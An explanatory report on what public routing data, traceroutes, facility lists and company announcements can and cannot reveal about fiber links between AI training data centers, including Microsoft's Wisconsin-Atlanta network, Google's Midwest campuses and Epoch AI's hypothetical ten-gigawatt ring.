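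Anthropic may have peers that CAIDA doesn't list, because CAIDA infers relationships from collectors' data, where a private link like the one between Cloud and Lab would be missing. The number of providers is also uncertain, because BigDataCloud's *ASN Lookup Tool* lists only Cloudflare as sending traffic to Anthropic's network. Netify describes the AS as dedicated to the Claude application, which suggests that it mainly connects users to Claude. The count of 768 addresses isn't a measure of how many chips Anthropic uses, because machines in a training cluster don't need public addresses.

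Public routing data contains almost nothing about OpenAI. A company can hold an AS number and still reach its users entirely through other companies' networks. Someone searching BGP data for OpenAI's campuses by its first AS number would find nothing, even though the Abilene campus is among the best documented anywhere.

CoreWeave lists so many exchanges and facilities that its network is easier to study, but AS paths still wouldn't show whose fiber it uses. If CoreWeave leased dark fiber from Zayo, for example, it would run the equipment at both ends itself, and the lease wouldn't add Zayo's AS number to any path.

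### Why many campuses share one network

Amazon's main network, AS16509, announced 14,063 prefixes in January 2026, more than any other AS, according to Bates and colleagues. bgp.tools, which ranks networks, lists it with 160.8 million IPv4 addresses. Amazon can use this one AS number for sites in many states because it owns them and can apply one routing policy to them all. An AS path that ends in 16509 could therefore lead to any of these sites.

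A link between two of these sites is internal, so it can't appear in an AS path. Engineers could double the capacity between two campuses, or take the link out of service, without changing any announcement to other networks. Collectors record the points where Amazon's network connects to others, and those points may be in a colocation facility far from either campus.

Probing from inside a cloud company's network may not help much. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) reports that traceroutes between machines within Google Cloud showed no intermediate routers.

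Sahoo and Acharya used five documented cable breaks from 2024 to test whether networks that share a cable can be identified because they lose their routes at the same time. They looked for pairs of affected network groups that both withdrew unusually many routes in the same minute. None of the 12 pairs did, while randomly shifting the data in time produced a match in 44% of trials. The networks reacted at different times, which spread the disruption over a longer period. The test used networks with separate AS numbers, which is easier than finding a link inside one company.

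BGP can show more when two training sites belong to different companies, because a link between them may cross from one AS to another. But if the companies connect privately and neither sends its routes to a collector, the link stays hidden, like the one between Cloud and Lab.

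## Can a network link be placed in a particular building?

Cloud and Lab, the two invented networks in the BGP example, have a private link that no collector recorded. A traceroute could still find it. Cloud rents out computers, so an analyst could rent one and send packets from it to Lab. Each packet carries a limit on how many routers may handle it, and the router where it reaches that limit discards it and sends back an error message. Traceroute starts with a limit of one and raises it by one each time, so the routers along the path reply in turn. If one of Lab's addresses comes right after one of Cloud's in the replies, the two networks probably connect at that point.

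Knowing that two networks connect doesn't show where they connect. *Mapping Peering Interconnections to a Facility* (Giotsas, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for finding the building, called constrained facility search, which combines traceroutes with lists of the colocation facilities that each network uses. The lists alone aren't enough, because many networks share a building without connecting to each other. Among the 47 operators that Sahoo and Acharya studied, 153 pairs share one campus in Marseille, and the records don't show which of those pairs exchange traffic there.

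### A search among five facilities

Suppose the traceroute shows that the link between Cloud and Lab is in a city with five facilities. The table lists who has equipment in each facility, including a local internet exchange.

| Facility | Cloud | Lab | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes |

The analyst first works out whether the connection is private or runs over the exchange. If one of the exchange's addresses had appeared between Cloud's addresses and Lab's, the two networks would be peering over the exchange. None did, so the connection is private.

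Both networks have equipment in facilities 2 and 3, so the link is probably in one of them. If they shared only one facility, we would place the link there. If they shared none, either the link would have to run between buildings or the lists would be incomplete.

To choose between facilities 2 and 3, the analyst looks for other connections on the same Cloud router. A router has several interfaces, each with its own address. In another traceroute, a different Cloud address comes just before one of the exchange's addresses, and Cloud and the exchange share facilities 1 and 3. The analyst then checks whether the two Cloud addresses belong to one router. Many routers number their outgoing packets from a single counter, so if the numbers in the replies from both addresses form one rising sequence, the replies probably come from the same router. If they do, that router must be in Facility 3, the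 only building that fits both connections.

If no such traceroute exists, the analyst runs new ones, starting with networks that share only a few facilities with Cloud, because those narrow the options most. Giotsas and colleagues repeated the process for up to 100 rounds.

This places Cloud's router but not necessarily Lab's. A private cable often stays within one building, but some facility operators connect separate buildings, and two networks that peer over an exchange may be in different buildings. A traceroute from Lab back to Cloud would help if the analyst could run one. Otherwise, Giotsas and colleagues assume that the far router is in whichever of its possible facilities is closest to the near router on the exchange's network. In a test at an Amsterdam exchange, this rule gave the right building 77% of the time.

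A missing entry can make the search return a single, wrong facility. Suppose Lab also has equipment in Facility 1 but hasn't listed it. Complete lists would leave facilities 1 and 3 as candidates, but the search returns only Facility 3, even if the router is in Facility 1.

### How often does it find the right building?

Giotsas and colleagues compiled a list of 1,694 facilities, starting from PeeringDB. They then checked 152 networks against the companies' own websites and found that PeeringDB was missing 1,424 facility entries for 61 of them. The websites described the missing sites in detail, so the companies weren't hiding them.

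In May 2015, researchers ran traceroutes toward several of the largest carriers and five content companies, including Google and Akamai. They had access to more than 8,500 measurement servers around the world. They traced each of 9,812 interfaces to a single building, about 71% of the interfaces they observed where networks met. For a third of the rest, they had no facility list for the network that owned the address.

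They checked the placements against four sources.

| Source of the correct answer | Right building | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two content delivery companies, for their own routers | 474 of 540 | 88% |
| Labels that carriers attach to BGP routes to record where they enter the network | 170 of 189 | 90% |
| Building codes in router names, confirmed by the operators | 282 of 313 | 90% |
| Exchange websites, for members present locally | 322 of 325 | 99% |

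The exchanges score highest because they publish complete lists of their facilities and members. The 88% is a better guide to a company whose facility list has gaps. Missing facilities caused 70% of the errors in that group, and 95% of the placements were at least in the right city. These percentages exclude interfaces that the search failed to place.

Giotsas and colleagues also deleted facilities from their list at random. Removing 500 of them, about 30%, changed the inferred building for 20% of the interfaces. Removing half left 30% of the previously placed interfaces without a location. An analyst with an incomplete list would therefore locate fewer interfaces and place some in the wrong building, and those errors would look no less certain than the correct results.

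### Codes in router names

The city abbreviations in router names, which iGDB used to find missing cities, can also help locate a single router. One router name on the carrier NTT's network contains "amazon" and "atlnga", which indicates a connection to Amazon in Atlanta, Georgia. Some operators also include a code for the building.

Most routers can't be located by name. Giotsas and colleagues could place only 32% of their interfaces this way, usually just to a city. *Overconfident Coordinates* (Klein, Wang and Bustamante, 2026) examined a broader sample of 52,784 router addresses from August 2025 and found location hints in the names of about 19%.

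The location taken from a router's name can also be wrong. An operator may move a router without renaming it or mistype the code, and software may misread an abbreviation. *How Cloud Traffic Goes Hiding* (Yeganeh, Durairajan and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to giving an error rate. The study took locations from the names of routers that connect to Amazon, then measured how quickly each router replied to computers in Amazon's regions. About 5,310 locations passed the test, but about 870, or roughly 14%, were too far away for the replies to have arrived so quickly. The true error rate could be higher, because a wrong location passes if it is close enough to the right one.

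### What a millisecond can rule out

Given the speed of light in fiber, a router whose reply arrives after 1 ms is at most about 100 km away by cable, and closer if it took time to answer. This limit can rule out a city but is far too coarse to identify a building. A facility 2 km farther away would add only 0.02 ms, which is well within the ordinary variation between replies.

A long delay may come from a detour as well as from spare cable or deliberate slack. Mathis (2026) explains in *Detecting Anomalous Topology, Routing Policies, and Congested Interconnections at Internet Scale* that networks without a local connection may exchange traffic through a distant one, and that constant queues on busy links can raise even the shortest measured delay. According to AquaLab's *Criticality of the Submarine Cable Network*, more than 20% of networks reach cloud companies over paths at least 6,700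 km longer than necessary.

The path may also change between measurements. In *Path persistence in the cloud*, Reda, Bogdanov and colleagues found that traffic between one large cloud company's data centers commonly switched paths every ten seconds or faster. An analyst who compares a single measurement with a fiber map could match it to the wrong route.

Delay works better for broad distinctions, such as whether a link crosses an ocean. Carisimo and his colleagues looked for links with much higher delay than the others on the same path and identified 85,620 of 2.7 million as intercontinental.

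### Checking a whole path at once

Klein and colleagues consider all the routers on a path together, combining names, delay and other clues. In one traceroute from South Africa to Hawaii, a commercial database put two successive routers in São Paulo and Miami. The delay rose by only 3 ms between them, enough for about 300 km of cable, so at least one location had to be wrong. Looking up each address separately might not have revealed the error.

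The software starts with a list of possible cities for each router and weights each city by how many sources support it and how reliable those sources are. It then penalizes any step from one city to the next that would require a signal to travel faster than light does in fiber. The output is the most likely sequence of cities and a score for how well the evidence fits together. With this method, called a hidden Markov model, a well-supported location can help correct a doubtful one nearby.

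Klein and colleagues tested the software on 6,555 paths whose router locations they had verified with separate measurements. On 94.2% of these paths, the average error was less than 200 km. This is good evidence that the method can find the right part of a country, but there can be several cities and hundreds of data centers within 200 km of an estimated location. The test was also easier than tracing a path to an unknown campus, because the researchers knew where both ends of each path were.

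In the same study, more than half of the paths based on DB-IP or IP2Location needed substantial correction, compared with 15% of those based on IPinfo.

### What traceroute can't see

Many large networks send traffic through tunnels. In MPLS, a common technique, the first router attaches a label to the packet, and later routers read the label to forward it. The operator can set these routers not to count toward the packet's hop limit, so they never send an error message. A router in Dallas and one in Chicago may then appear to be neighbors even if the packet passed through several others between them. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* reports that an attempt to expose such tunnels on routes between Amazon and Google Cloud regions revealed less than 1% of them.

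Some routers don't reply, which usually leaves a gap in the list. When the gap falls at the border between two networks, the analyst can't tell which interface to place. Giotsas and colleagues discarded paths where the router at an exchange didn't reply.

Optical equipment never appears in a traceroute because it amplifies or redirects light without reading the packets. Two consecutive routers in the trace might be connected by a short cable in one room or by 1,000 km of fiber with many amplifiers. The delay would distinguish these cases but wouldn't show which conduit the fiber follows.

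Finally, a traceroute can reveal a link only if its packets cross that link. If a company reserves a link for training, an outsider's packets will take another path, and the resulting list of routers will look normal.

### How Amazon's connections go unnoticed

Yeganeh and colleagues tested how much an outsider could learn from inside a cloud company's network. They rented a small virtual computer in each of 15 Amazon regions and, over 16 days in August 2018, sent traceroutes to 15.6 million addresses, one in each block of 256. They then probed the remaining addresses in every block where they had found the customer's side of a connection, since other connections were likely to be nearby.

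Only about 8% of the first set of traceroutes reached their target, presumably in part because many of the addresses weren't in use. But 77% left Amazon's network, which was enough for the study.

The border between networks can be hard to identify even when every router replies. The two ends of a cable normally use neighboring addresses that belong to one of the two companies. If Amazon supplies both, the customer's router replies with an Amazon address, and the border seems to be one router farther along than it is. Yeganeh and colleagues used several tests to catch this mistake. For example, an address that belongs to an exchange shows whose router replied, because each member of the exchange has its own address. At least one test supported 87.8% of the addresses they identified as Amazon's side of a connection.

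The traceroutes showed about 3,300 networks connected directly to Amazon. Public BGP data showed only 250, of which the traceroutes found 226. More than 3,000 of the connections found by traceroute, or over 90%, were therefore missing from the public BGP data.

The study's own figure for "hidden" connections is much lower, at 33.29%. It appears to count only private connections, because it almost exactly matches the share of Amazon's neighbors with a private connection absent from BGP. Most of the other missing connections run over public exchanges, where an analyst could at least look up the members. The 90% figure is more useful to someone relying on BGP alone.

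Some of the private connections are virtual. A company can buy one port on a switch in a colocation facility and use it to connect to several cloud providers, without a separate cable to each. Ordinary traceroutes can't detect the switch. To find these connections, Yeganeh and colleagues repeated their measurements from the Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle clouds. If the same customer address appeared next to both Amazon and another provider, they concluded that the customer was using a shared port. About 20% of the customer addresses met this test, nearly all of them shared with Microsoft.

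The real share is probably higher, because the test misses customers who use their port only for Amazon. It also misses virtual connections with private addresses, which other Amazon customers can't reach. An AI developer that connected to Amazon this way wouldn't appear in the study, no matter how many computers the researchers rented.

The connections were harder to locate than to detect. Yeganeh and colleagues traced half of the interfaces to a metropolitan area or a more precise location, and another 30% only to an Amazon region. None of the interfaces on Amazon's side had a name that could help locate it. If one replied within 2 ms to a packet from the nearest region, the researchers assigned it to the closest facility where Amazon had its own border routers, or only to the metropolitan area if the area had several such facilities. A reply within 2 ms can come from up to 200 km of cable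 away, so this is a reasonable guess about the city but a weaker one about the building.

No one outside Amazon knew the true locations, so the researchers hid some of their most reliable locations and tried to infer them from the rest. They recovered 57% of the hidden locations, and more than 99% of the locations they inferred matched the hidden ones. But the hidden locations came from the same kinds of clues, so the test mainly shows that the clues are consistent with one another.

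The customers' routers were in 305 metropolitan areas, but Amazon was present in only 74, so many customers evidently connected from a distance. An Amazon router and a customer's router that appear next to each other in a traceroute could easily be in different cities.

### From routers to cables

Recent studies have tried to connect router locations to the physical routes between them. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) does this for 48 Amazon and Google Cloud regions to estimate the carbon emissions from moving data. It discards router locations that are uncertain by more than 100 km, then uses iGDB's fiber map to find the shortest path through the rest. At the median, the estimated emissions are two to three times those based on traceroute alone, largely because the map adds equipment that traceroute misses.

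The study describes this combined method as the most accurate because it uses the most information. That is plausible, but comparing the methods with one another shows only how much they differ. The routes also come from public internet traffic, used as a stand-in for the cloud companies' private links. They are reasonable for estimating emissions, where being off by one highway matters little, but they aren't evidence of the route Amazon or Google uses.

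Undersea links are better validated, partly because there are far fewer cables to choose from and their landing points are public. *Nautilus* (2023) matches pairs of routers to undersea cables. In a test using measurements between computers near known landing points, the expected cable was its first choice for 77% of the links, among its other choices for 19%, and absent for 4%. In another test, which compared traceroutes from before, during and after cable failures, links that Nautilus had assigned to a broken cable disappeared during the outage. This is stronger evidence than a match in length, because a break affects the actual cable and not every route of similar length.

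Calypso, a newer system, also maps traceroutes to undersea cables. In *Threading the Ocean* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues validated it through case studies of real events, and they present it again in *Calypso's Voyage* (2026). Case studies can show that a method explains particular events, but they don't give an error rate for an ordinary link.

Even perfect maps of undersea cables would be of little use for tracing a link between two campuses in the same country. An analyst would have to choose which road, railway or pipeline the link follows, and land links rarely have a well-documented outage that could test the choice.

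### Why most training links can't be placed

Constrained facility search works best when two companies publish their facilities, their routers reply and the analyst has a computer whose packets cross the link. Some connections in the AI industry could meet these conditions. For example, PeeringDB lists only two facilities that xAI and CoreWeave share, in Atlanta and in Ashburn, Virginia. If a traceroute showed a direct connection between the two networks, those facilities would be the only candidates. They are more than 800 km apart, so a router that answered a computer in Atlanta within 1 ms couldn't be in Ashburn.

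The search has no starting point for a link between two campuses with the same owner, because the link is internal to one network. The facility lists don't help either, since a training campus doesn't need to be a place where networks meet.

Getting a packet onto the link is just as difficult. Anyone can rent a computer in an Amazon region, but not on a campus that a company reserves for training its own models. The machines there may also have no public addresses, so an outsider would have no target for a traceroute.

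In such cases, the buildings at the two ends may be easy to identify, since satellite images and permits have often revealed them already. Evidence that a link exists between them is still missing, and traceroute can't provide it.

The chances of placing a link are better when an AI developer rents computers from a cloud company. The two companies may exchange training data or customers' requests over a connection with public addresses, and a traceroute from inside the cloud company's network might cross it. The search could then find the building where the two networks meet. However, that building would probably be a colocation facility in a large city, and the chips could be hundreds of kilometers away.

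## Can outsiders tell which training sites are linked, and by what route?

Outsiders usually learn about a private link between two campuses from its owner, because traceroute packets rarely cross such links. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that a dedicated network connects its new AI data center in Atlanta to its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The network also connects to some of the company's older AI supercomputers, and Microsoft plans to extend it to sites under construction. The two campuses are roughly 700 miles apart, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025).

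An analyst therefore knows both ends of this link without inferring them, but Microsoft's posts don't give its route, capacity or number of strands. Their only figure for the fiber is a length of 120,000 miles, which is less informative than it seems.

### What could 120,000 miles of fiber be?

Microsoft wrote that it had delivered "over 120,000 new fiber miles across the US last year". A fiber mile is a mile of one strand, so the length of the route depends on how many strands run side by side. If all of this fiber lay between the two campuses, on a route of exactly 700 miles, the number of strands would be:

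120,000 fiber miles / 700 route miles ≈ 171 strands

Buried routes are seldom straight, and the median conduit in the InterTubes data was about 20% longer than a straight line. At that ratio, the route between the two campuses would be 840 miles long, and Microsoft's fiber would be enough for about 143 strands. The same fiber would fill a 432-strand cable for only about 278 miles, well short of the distance between the campuses.

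| Strands side by side | Route miles that 120,000 fiber miles would cover |
|---|---|
| 2 (one pair) | 60,000 |
| 171 | about 700 |
| 240 | 500 |
| 288 | about 417 |
| 432 | about 278 |

The fiber is also spread across the country, and Microsoft doesn't say how much of it serves these two campuses.

It's also unclear what Microsoft means by "new." In its other post, Microsoft says it built some of the AI network's fiber recently but acquired the rest years ago and repurposed it. It also says the 120,000 miles increased its overall mileage by more than 25% in one year. If the whole increase came from this fiber, Microsoft had less than 480,000 miles before and has less than 600,000 now. But repurposing fiber it already owned wouldn't normally increase its total, so Microsoft may be counting slightly different things in the two posts.

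If Microsoft bought or leased the older fiber from a carrier, the deal may predate the AI network, and a search for recent contracts that mention AI would miss it. There may also be no carrier contract, because large cloud companies prefer to build their own networks and hire construction companies directly, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). But the conduit that holds an older cable may already appear on the 2015 InterTubes map.

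The mileage doesn't show whether the link is fast enough for training either. One pair of strands over 700 miles uses 1,400 fiber miles, about 1% of Microsoft's total. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that pair could move the gradients from a Llama-scale training step in about an eighth of a second. So Microsoft could have enough fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta to train a large model even if nearly all of the new fiber lay elsewhere.

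### How the press misread the figure

SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft had installed the 120,000 miles of cable "at the facility" in Atlanta to connect the chips, but Microsoft was describing a nationwide network between sites. Converge Digest described the network as "currently spanning over 120,000 miles", which a reader could easily mistake for its length on a map, although a cable that long would cross the United States more than 40 times.

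A similar figure for the Wisconsin campus makes confusion more likely. InfoCity's *Microsoft запустил Fairwater* (2026) reports that the campus will use about 180,000 km (112,000 miles) of optical fiber. ServerNews' *Глава Microsoft пообещал досрочно ввести в эксплуатацию самый мощный в мире ИИ* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the fiber there could circle the planet four times. Most of that fiber presumably runs between racks of computers, so the figure doesn't show the route to Atlanta.

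Microsoft's statement in November 2025 that its Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses "are directly connected" isn't evidence that they were already training a model together that year. Atlanta had begun operating the month before, but in April 2026 ServerNews still described the direct connection as something to come. Microsoft had only recently finished its first data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, when WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) appeared in June. Part of the Wisconsin campus may have been running earlier, and Atlanta could have used the network to reach older supercomputers.

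### Google describes the training but not the places

Google has disclosed more about its training runs than about where they took place. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes training Gemini Ultra on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in multiple data centers. Google split the model across the chips within each large group, called a SuperPod, and used data parallelism between SuperPods. The data centers synchronized at every training step, and Google judged its network fast enough for this.

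According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google also trained its later models across multiple data centers, using several pods of 8,960 chips each. Neither hardware description names a city.

Epoch AI tried to narrow down the location from the size of the run. It guessed from the model's release date that training took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also assumed that the run lasted 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and used 30% of each chip's peak speed. One pod could then perform:

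8,960 chips × 918 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations

Google would therefore have needed roughly 2 to 20 pods, with a total power of about 20 to 200 MW. Epoch AI suspects the pods were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

The reasoning is sensible, but the range is wide and the location is a guess. A training run using 20 MW or even 200 MW would fit on many of Google's campuses. The estimate is more useful as a warning that "multiple data centers" may mean separate buildings on one campus. Epoch AI's own database would count those buildings as one data center, and the link between them might be shorter than a kilometer.

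Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said in the company's announcement that developers need to train across multiple regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Google had reported training across data centers two years earlier. Both statements could be true if Google's data centers were all in one region.

### Google's clusters in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a much more specific account of Google's sites. The article, which also advertises SemiAnalysis's model of data center construction, identifies two regions where Google has several large campuses close together.

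One region is on the border between Iowa and Nebraska. The campuses in Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles from one another, and the one in Lincoln is about 50 miles away. The article forecast that the four would form a training cluster of about 1 GW by 2026. The other region is around Columbus, Ohio, where the article expected three campuses to total 1 GW by the end of 2025. It also suggested that Google could connect the two regions and train one model across both.

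The sites themselves are well documented. Google confirmed in 2023 that it was behind the Lincoln project, long code-named Agate (News From The States, 2023). That was before the SemiAnalysis article, so the article can't be credited with predicting it. The Omaha site began operating in 2024, according to Valley News Today, and Google lists Papillion, Omaha and Lincoln on its website. In May 2025, Google said it would invest another $7 billion in Iowa, including an expansion at Council Bluffs (Google, 2025).

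The evidence for a link is weaker. The article says that Google was upgrading the sites with high-bandwidth fiber, but doesn't explain how its authors learned this. Google described the Omaha, Council Bluffs and Lincoln area as a "regional hub" in a 2023 statement quoted in K-LOVE's *Google Will Invest $1.2B For New Data Center In Nebraska*. But the statement mentions Search, Maps and cloud services alongside AI, and a company can call several sites a hub without training one model across them.

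| Claim about the Iowa and Nebraska campuses | What Google and local reports add |
|---|---|
| Google has four campuses there | Confirmed |
| The campuses are expanding | Confirmed for Council Bluffs; new buildings in Omaha and Lincoln |
| They would total about 1 GW by 2026 | The announcements give dollars, not megawatts |
| High-bandwidth fiber joins them | Not confirmed in these announcements |
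| Google trains one model across them | Google confirms training across several sites, but doesn't name them |

The 2025 announcement also shows why grouping sites by company and state is risky. It includes a new data center in Cedar Rapids, across Iowa from Council Bluffs. Google may connect the two for training, but including both in one announcement is no reason to think so.

More recent statements by Google make training across sites more plausible without showing where it happens. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, April 2026) says that Google uses its Jupiter network to connect multiple sites "for very large training runs". Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. A million chips would require at least eight data centers of that size.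 But this is a claim about what the equipment can do, so it doesn't prove that Google has run a job on a million chips or that eight particular campuses share one.

Patel and colleagues came closer to a testable prediction when they reported in 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses and train models across the country. Microsoft's announcement 14 months later confirmed that it was building such a network but didn't identify a model the company had trained this way.

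### How distance changes the equipment

The distance between two sites affects how much equipment a link needs, and therefore how much an outsider might find. Patel and colleagues report that large cloud companies typically lay thousands of fiber pairs between data centers less than about 50 km apart. They can plug small optical devices called transceivers directly into the network switches at both ends. This wastes fiber but saves space in the data center and needs little equipment that would be visible outside.

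Lincoln is about 80 km from Google's other campuses in the region. Some transceivers of this kind can reach 120 km or more, so even that link might not need much specialized equipment.

Longer routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km, and some routes of several thousand kilometers also need stations that receive the signal and send a fresh copy. This equipment needs space and electricity, but its presence wouldn't identify the customer, because a carrier could amplify many customers' signals in the same place.

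It is also hard to judge a link's capacity from its construction or trench permits. Digging accounts for so much of the cost that laying 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200, according to Patel and colleagues.

The capacity of each strand can also change, because an operator can start with a few wavelengths of light and add more as demand grows. A link might carry ten times as much data as it did a year earlier without any digging.

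### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt network

The 23 sites in Epoch AI's calculation are hypothetical data centers of 300 to 800 MW each, near gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States. Together they would use 10 GW, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect them in a ring. As a hard test for the network, Epoch AI chose a model with 72 trillion parameters, compared with 2 trillion for the largest model whose training it knew in detail.

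Epoch AI first estimated how often the data centers would have to exchange gradients. It assumed 2,000 trillion tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes) of training data and batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps. A 100-day run would allow about 4.8 seconds per step. To keep the slowdown to about 5%, each exchange could take no more than about a quarter of a second.

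Each parameter has a gradient of 16 bits, so the whole set is:

72 × 10¹² parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 1.15 petabits

In Epoch AI's scheme, the data centers split the gradients into parts and pass them around the ring in both directions, each adding its own contribution. Each link carries about 1.15 petabits each way. Sending that much at 6 petabits per second (Pbps) takes about 0.19 seconds. Light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km, for a total of about 0.22 seconds.

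A pair of strands with 64 channels of 800 Gbps each carries 51.2 Tbps, so the number of pairs is:

6,000 Tbps / 51.2 Tbps ≈ 117

Epoch AI rounds this to 120 pairs, or 240 strands. The link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large undersea cable across the Atlantic, but would fit in one standard 288-strand cable.

| Part of the project | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Burying 4,800 km of fiber, including materials | $290 million |
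| Network switches at the 23 data centers | $120 million |
| Whole network | $410 million |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
| AI servers | $150 billion |

The network would cost less than 0.5% as much as the buildings, and less than 0.2% as much as the buildings and servers together. The estimate excludes amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to add only $2.4 million to $4.8 million.

### What the low cost means for outsiders

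The low cost suggests these links would be much harder to find than the sites they join. Even the smallest of the 23 data centers would use 300 MW, and its cooling equipment and power supply would probably be visible in satellite images. The average link would cost about $18 million, which a company could include in a general network budget, and investors would have little reason to ask about it.

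Digging the whole route would be the most visible way to build the network. Epoch AI assumes that the cable would follow major highways and notes that permits for construction across several states would be complex to arrange. Each permit could leave a public record. But a company might avoid most of the digging by using fiber already in the ground, and outsiders might then have to rely on a lease or an announcement for evidence of the link.

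Epoch AI's network would also need about six times as much fiber as Microsoft has announced. Its 4,800 km (about 2,980-mile) route, with 240 strands, would contain about 716,000 fiber miles, compared with Microsoft's 120,000. Microsoft's network may still be large enough for joint training, because Epoch AI deliberately chose an enormous model, and a smaller one has fewer gradients to exchange. Developers can also synchronize less often, so a low-bandwidth link doesn't rule out a joint run.

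The ring directly links only 23 of the 253 possible pairs among its 23 data centers, but all 23 data centers would train the same model. An analyst who assumed that two sites without a direct cable work separately would be wrong about the other 230 pairs. Microsoft's two campuses could likewise exchange data through another site on its network, though the company describes their connection as direct.

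Epoch AI expects companies to keep training on one campus when they can, because a single campus is simpler to run and has fewer links that can fail. It expects them to build single sites of up to about 1 GW, and to prefer a network of sites for projects above 10 GW. So an analyst who finds two medium-sized campuses with the same owner would be wrong to assume that they train together just because they could.

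### How a carbon study drew routes between cloud regions

Even when a company confirms a link, outsiders still have to work out its route, which involves many choices. For example, *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* combines traceroutes with iGDB's fiber map to work out routes joining 19 Amazon regions and 29 Google Cloud regions.

The researchers began with a CAIDA dataset of routers and their connections, built from public traceroutes. They matched the public addresses of each cloud region to routers in the dataset, then looked for the shortest paths between regions. Many of these paths took strange detours. When the location database listed a router only as being in the United States, it placed the router in Kansas by default, and routers in Europe similarly ended up in Stockholm.

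After discarding the vague locations, the researchers also removed routes that began or ended in the wrong region and routes more than twice the straight-line distance. If several routes remained, they chose the most common one that was at least 1.2 times the minimum distance. These are reasonable ways to remove errors, but they also make the results look more plausible than the raw data. If a company really used a route more than twice the straight-line distance, the filter would delete it.

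The researchers then fitted the routes to iGDB's map. Its land and undersea cables come from different sources, so the researchers had to join them. Many cloud regions weren't near a major peering city, and they connected these by hand to the nearest fiber. They also added places where Amazon and Google connect to other networks. Finally, the software found the shortest path, either directly between the two regions or through the cities that traceroute had revealed.

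The researchers give two reasons to think a cloud company's own fiber would follow similar paths. Companies often share conduits, and a cloud company probably wants to exchange traffic with other networks in major cities. The first reason also applies to fiber between training campuses, since InterTubes found that most conduits had several users. The second applies less, because a link that carries only gradients doesn't need to connect to other networks along the way.

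The route lengths in the finished dataset are less precise than they look. Its sample record for a route between Amazon's regions in Virginia and Sweden lists nine routers and a length of 7,889.28 km. That figure is given to the nearest 10 meters, but it comes from measuring a line that software drew on a map, and the real cable could be hundreds of kilometers longer.

The researchers chose not to model the cloud companies' private links because they wanted estimates that would apply to any data center near the same places. They also didn't check their results against the routes Amazon or Google uses, so there is no error rate to apply to a new pair of sites.

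The same method could suggest a route between Mount Pleasant and Atlanta, but only as a starting point for searching public records. Microsoft says it has tried to make its connections as direct as possible, which lends some support to shorter routes. However, the software would return only the shortest path, even if another was only slightly longer.

### From two known sites to one training run

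After locating two AI data centers, an analyst needs several more facts to conclude that they train a model together. The table compares Microsoft's two campuses with Google's group in Iowa and Nebraska.

| What has to be true | Wisconsin and Atlanta | Google's Iowa and Nebraska campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends run AI chips at the same time | Stated by Microsoft | Sites confirmed; large numbers of AI chips inferred |
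| Fiber joins the sites | Stated | Inferred |
| The company has working strands on that fiber | Stated | Inferred |
| The link has enough capacity | Microsoft built it for training but gives no capacity | Inferred |
| One tenant uses chips at both ends | Plausible, but there are several tenants | Plausible, since Google trains its own models |
| One training job uses both sites at once | A stated purpose, with no particular run named | Google describes such runs but doesn't name the sites |

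Analysts can easily be too confident about a chain like this. If each of the six statements has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The actual probabilities will vary by case. Microsoft's announcement makes the first few statements nearly certain for its own campuses, but most of the chain for Google's campuses still depends on inference.

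A company can make the whole chain of inference unnecessary by naming the sites where it trained a model. If Google had named the data centers in the Gemini 2.5 report, nobody would need to estimate the capacity of the fiber between them. If Microsoft named a model that it had trained in Wisconsin and Atlanta, that would establish the joint run, and the route would matter only for mapping the cable itself.

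Identifying the tenant is especially hard at Microsoft's sites. Microsoft says its network will support OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team, its Copilot products and other AI work. SiliconANGLE also lists the French developer Mistral AI and xAI as customers of the Atlanta site. OpenAI could be training one model in Atlanta while Microsoft trains another in Wisconsin, and the link between the sites could still be busy carrying copies of data for both.

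Even if one tenant used both campuses, each campus might be doing a different part of the work. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, describes the project as "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft also plans to use the network for other work, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that the first stage of training typically stays at one site, while other stages can run elsewhere. If Microsoft had said this, it would suggest a significant limit on joint training, but the claim doesn't appear in either of Microsoft's posts. According to a note at the end of the article, GPT-5 helped write parts of it.

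A fiber map would look the same whether two campuses synchronized at every training step or shared work in a way that needed much less capacity. For example, computers in Atlanta could generate practice problems and send them to Wisconsin, where other computers would use them to train a model. Both campuses would have contributed to the model without exchanging gradients.

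## What do open sources miss?

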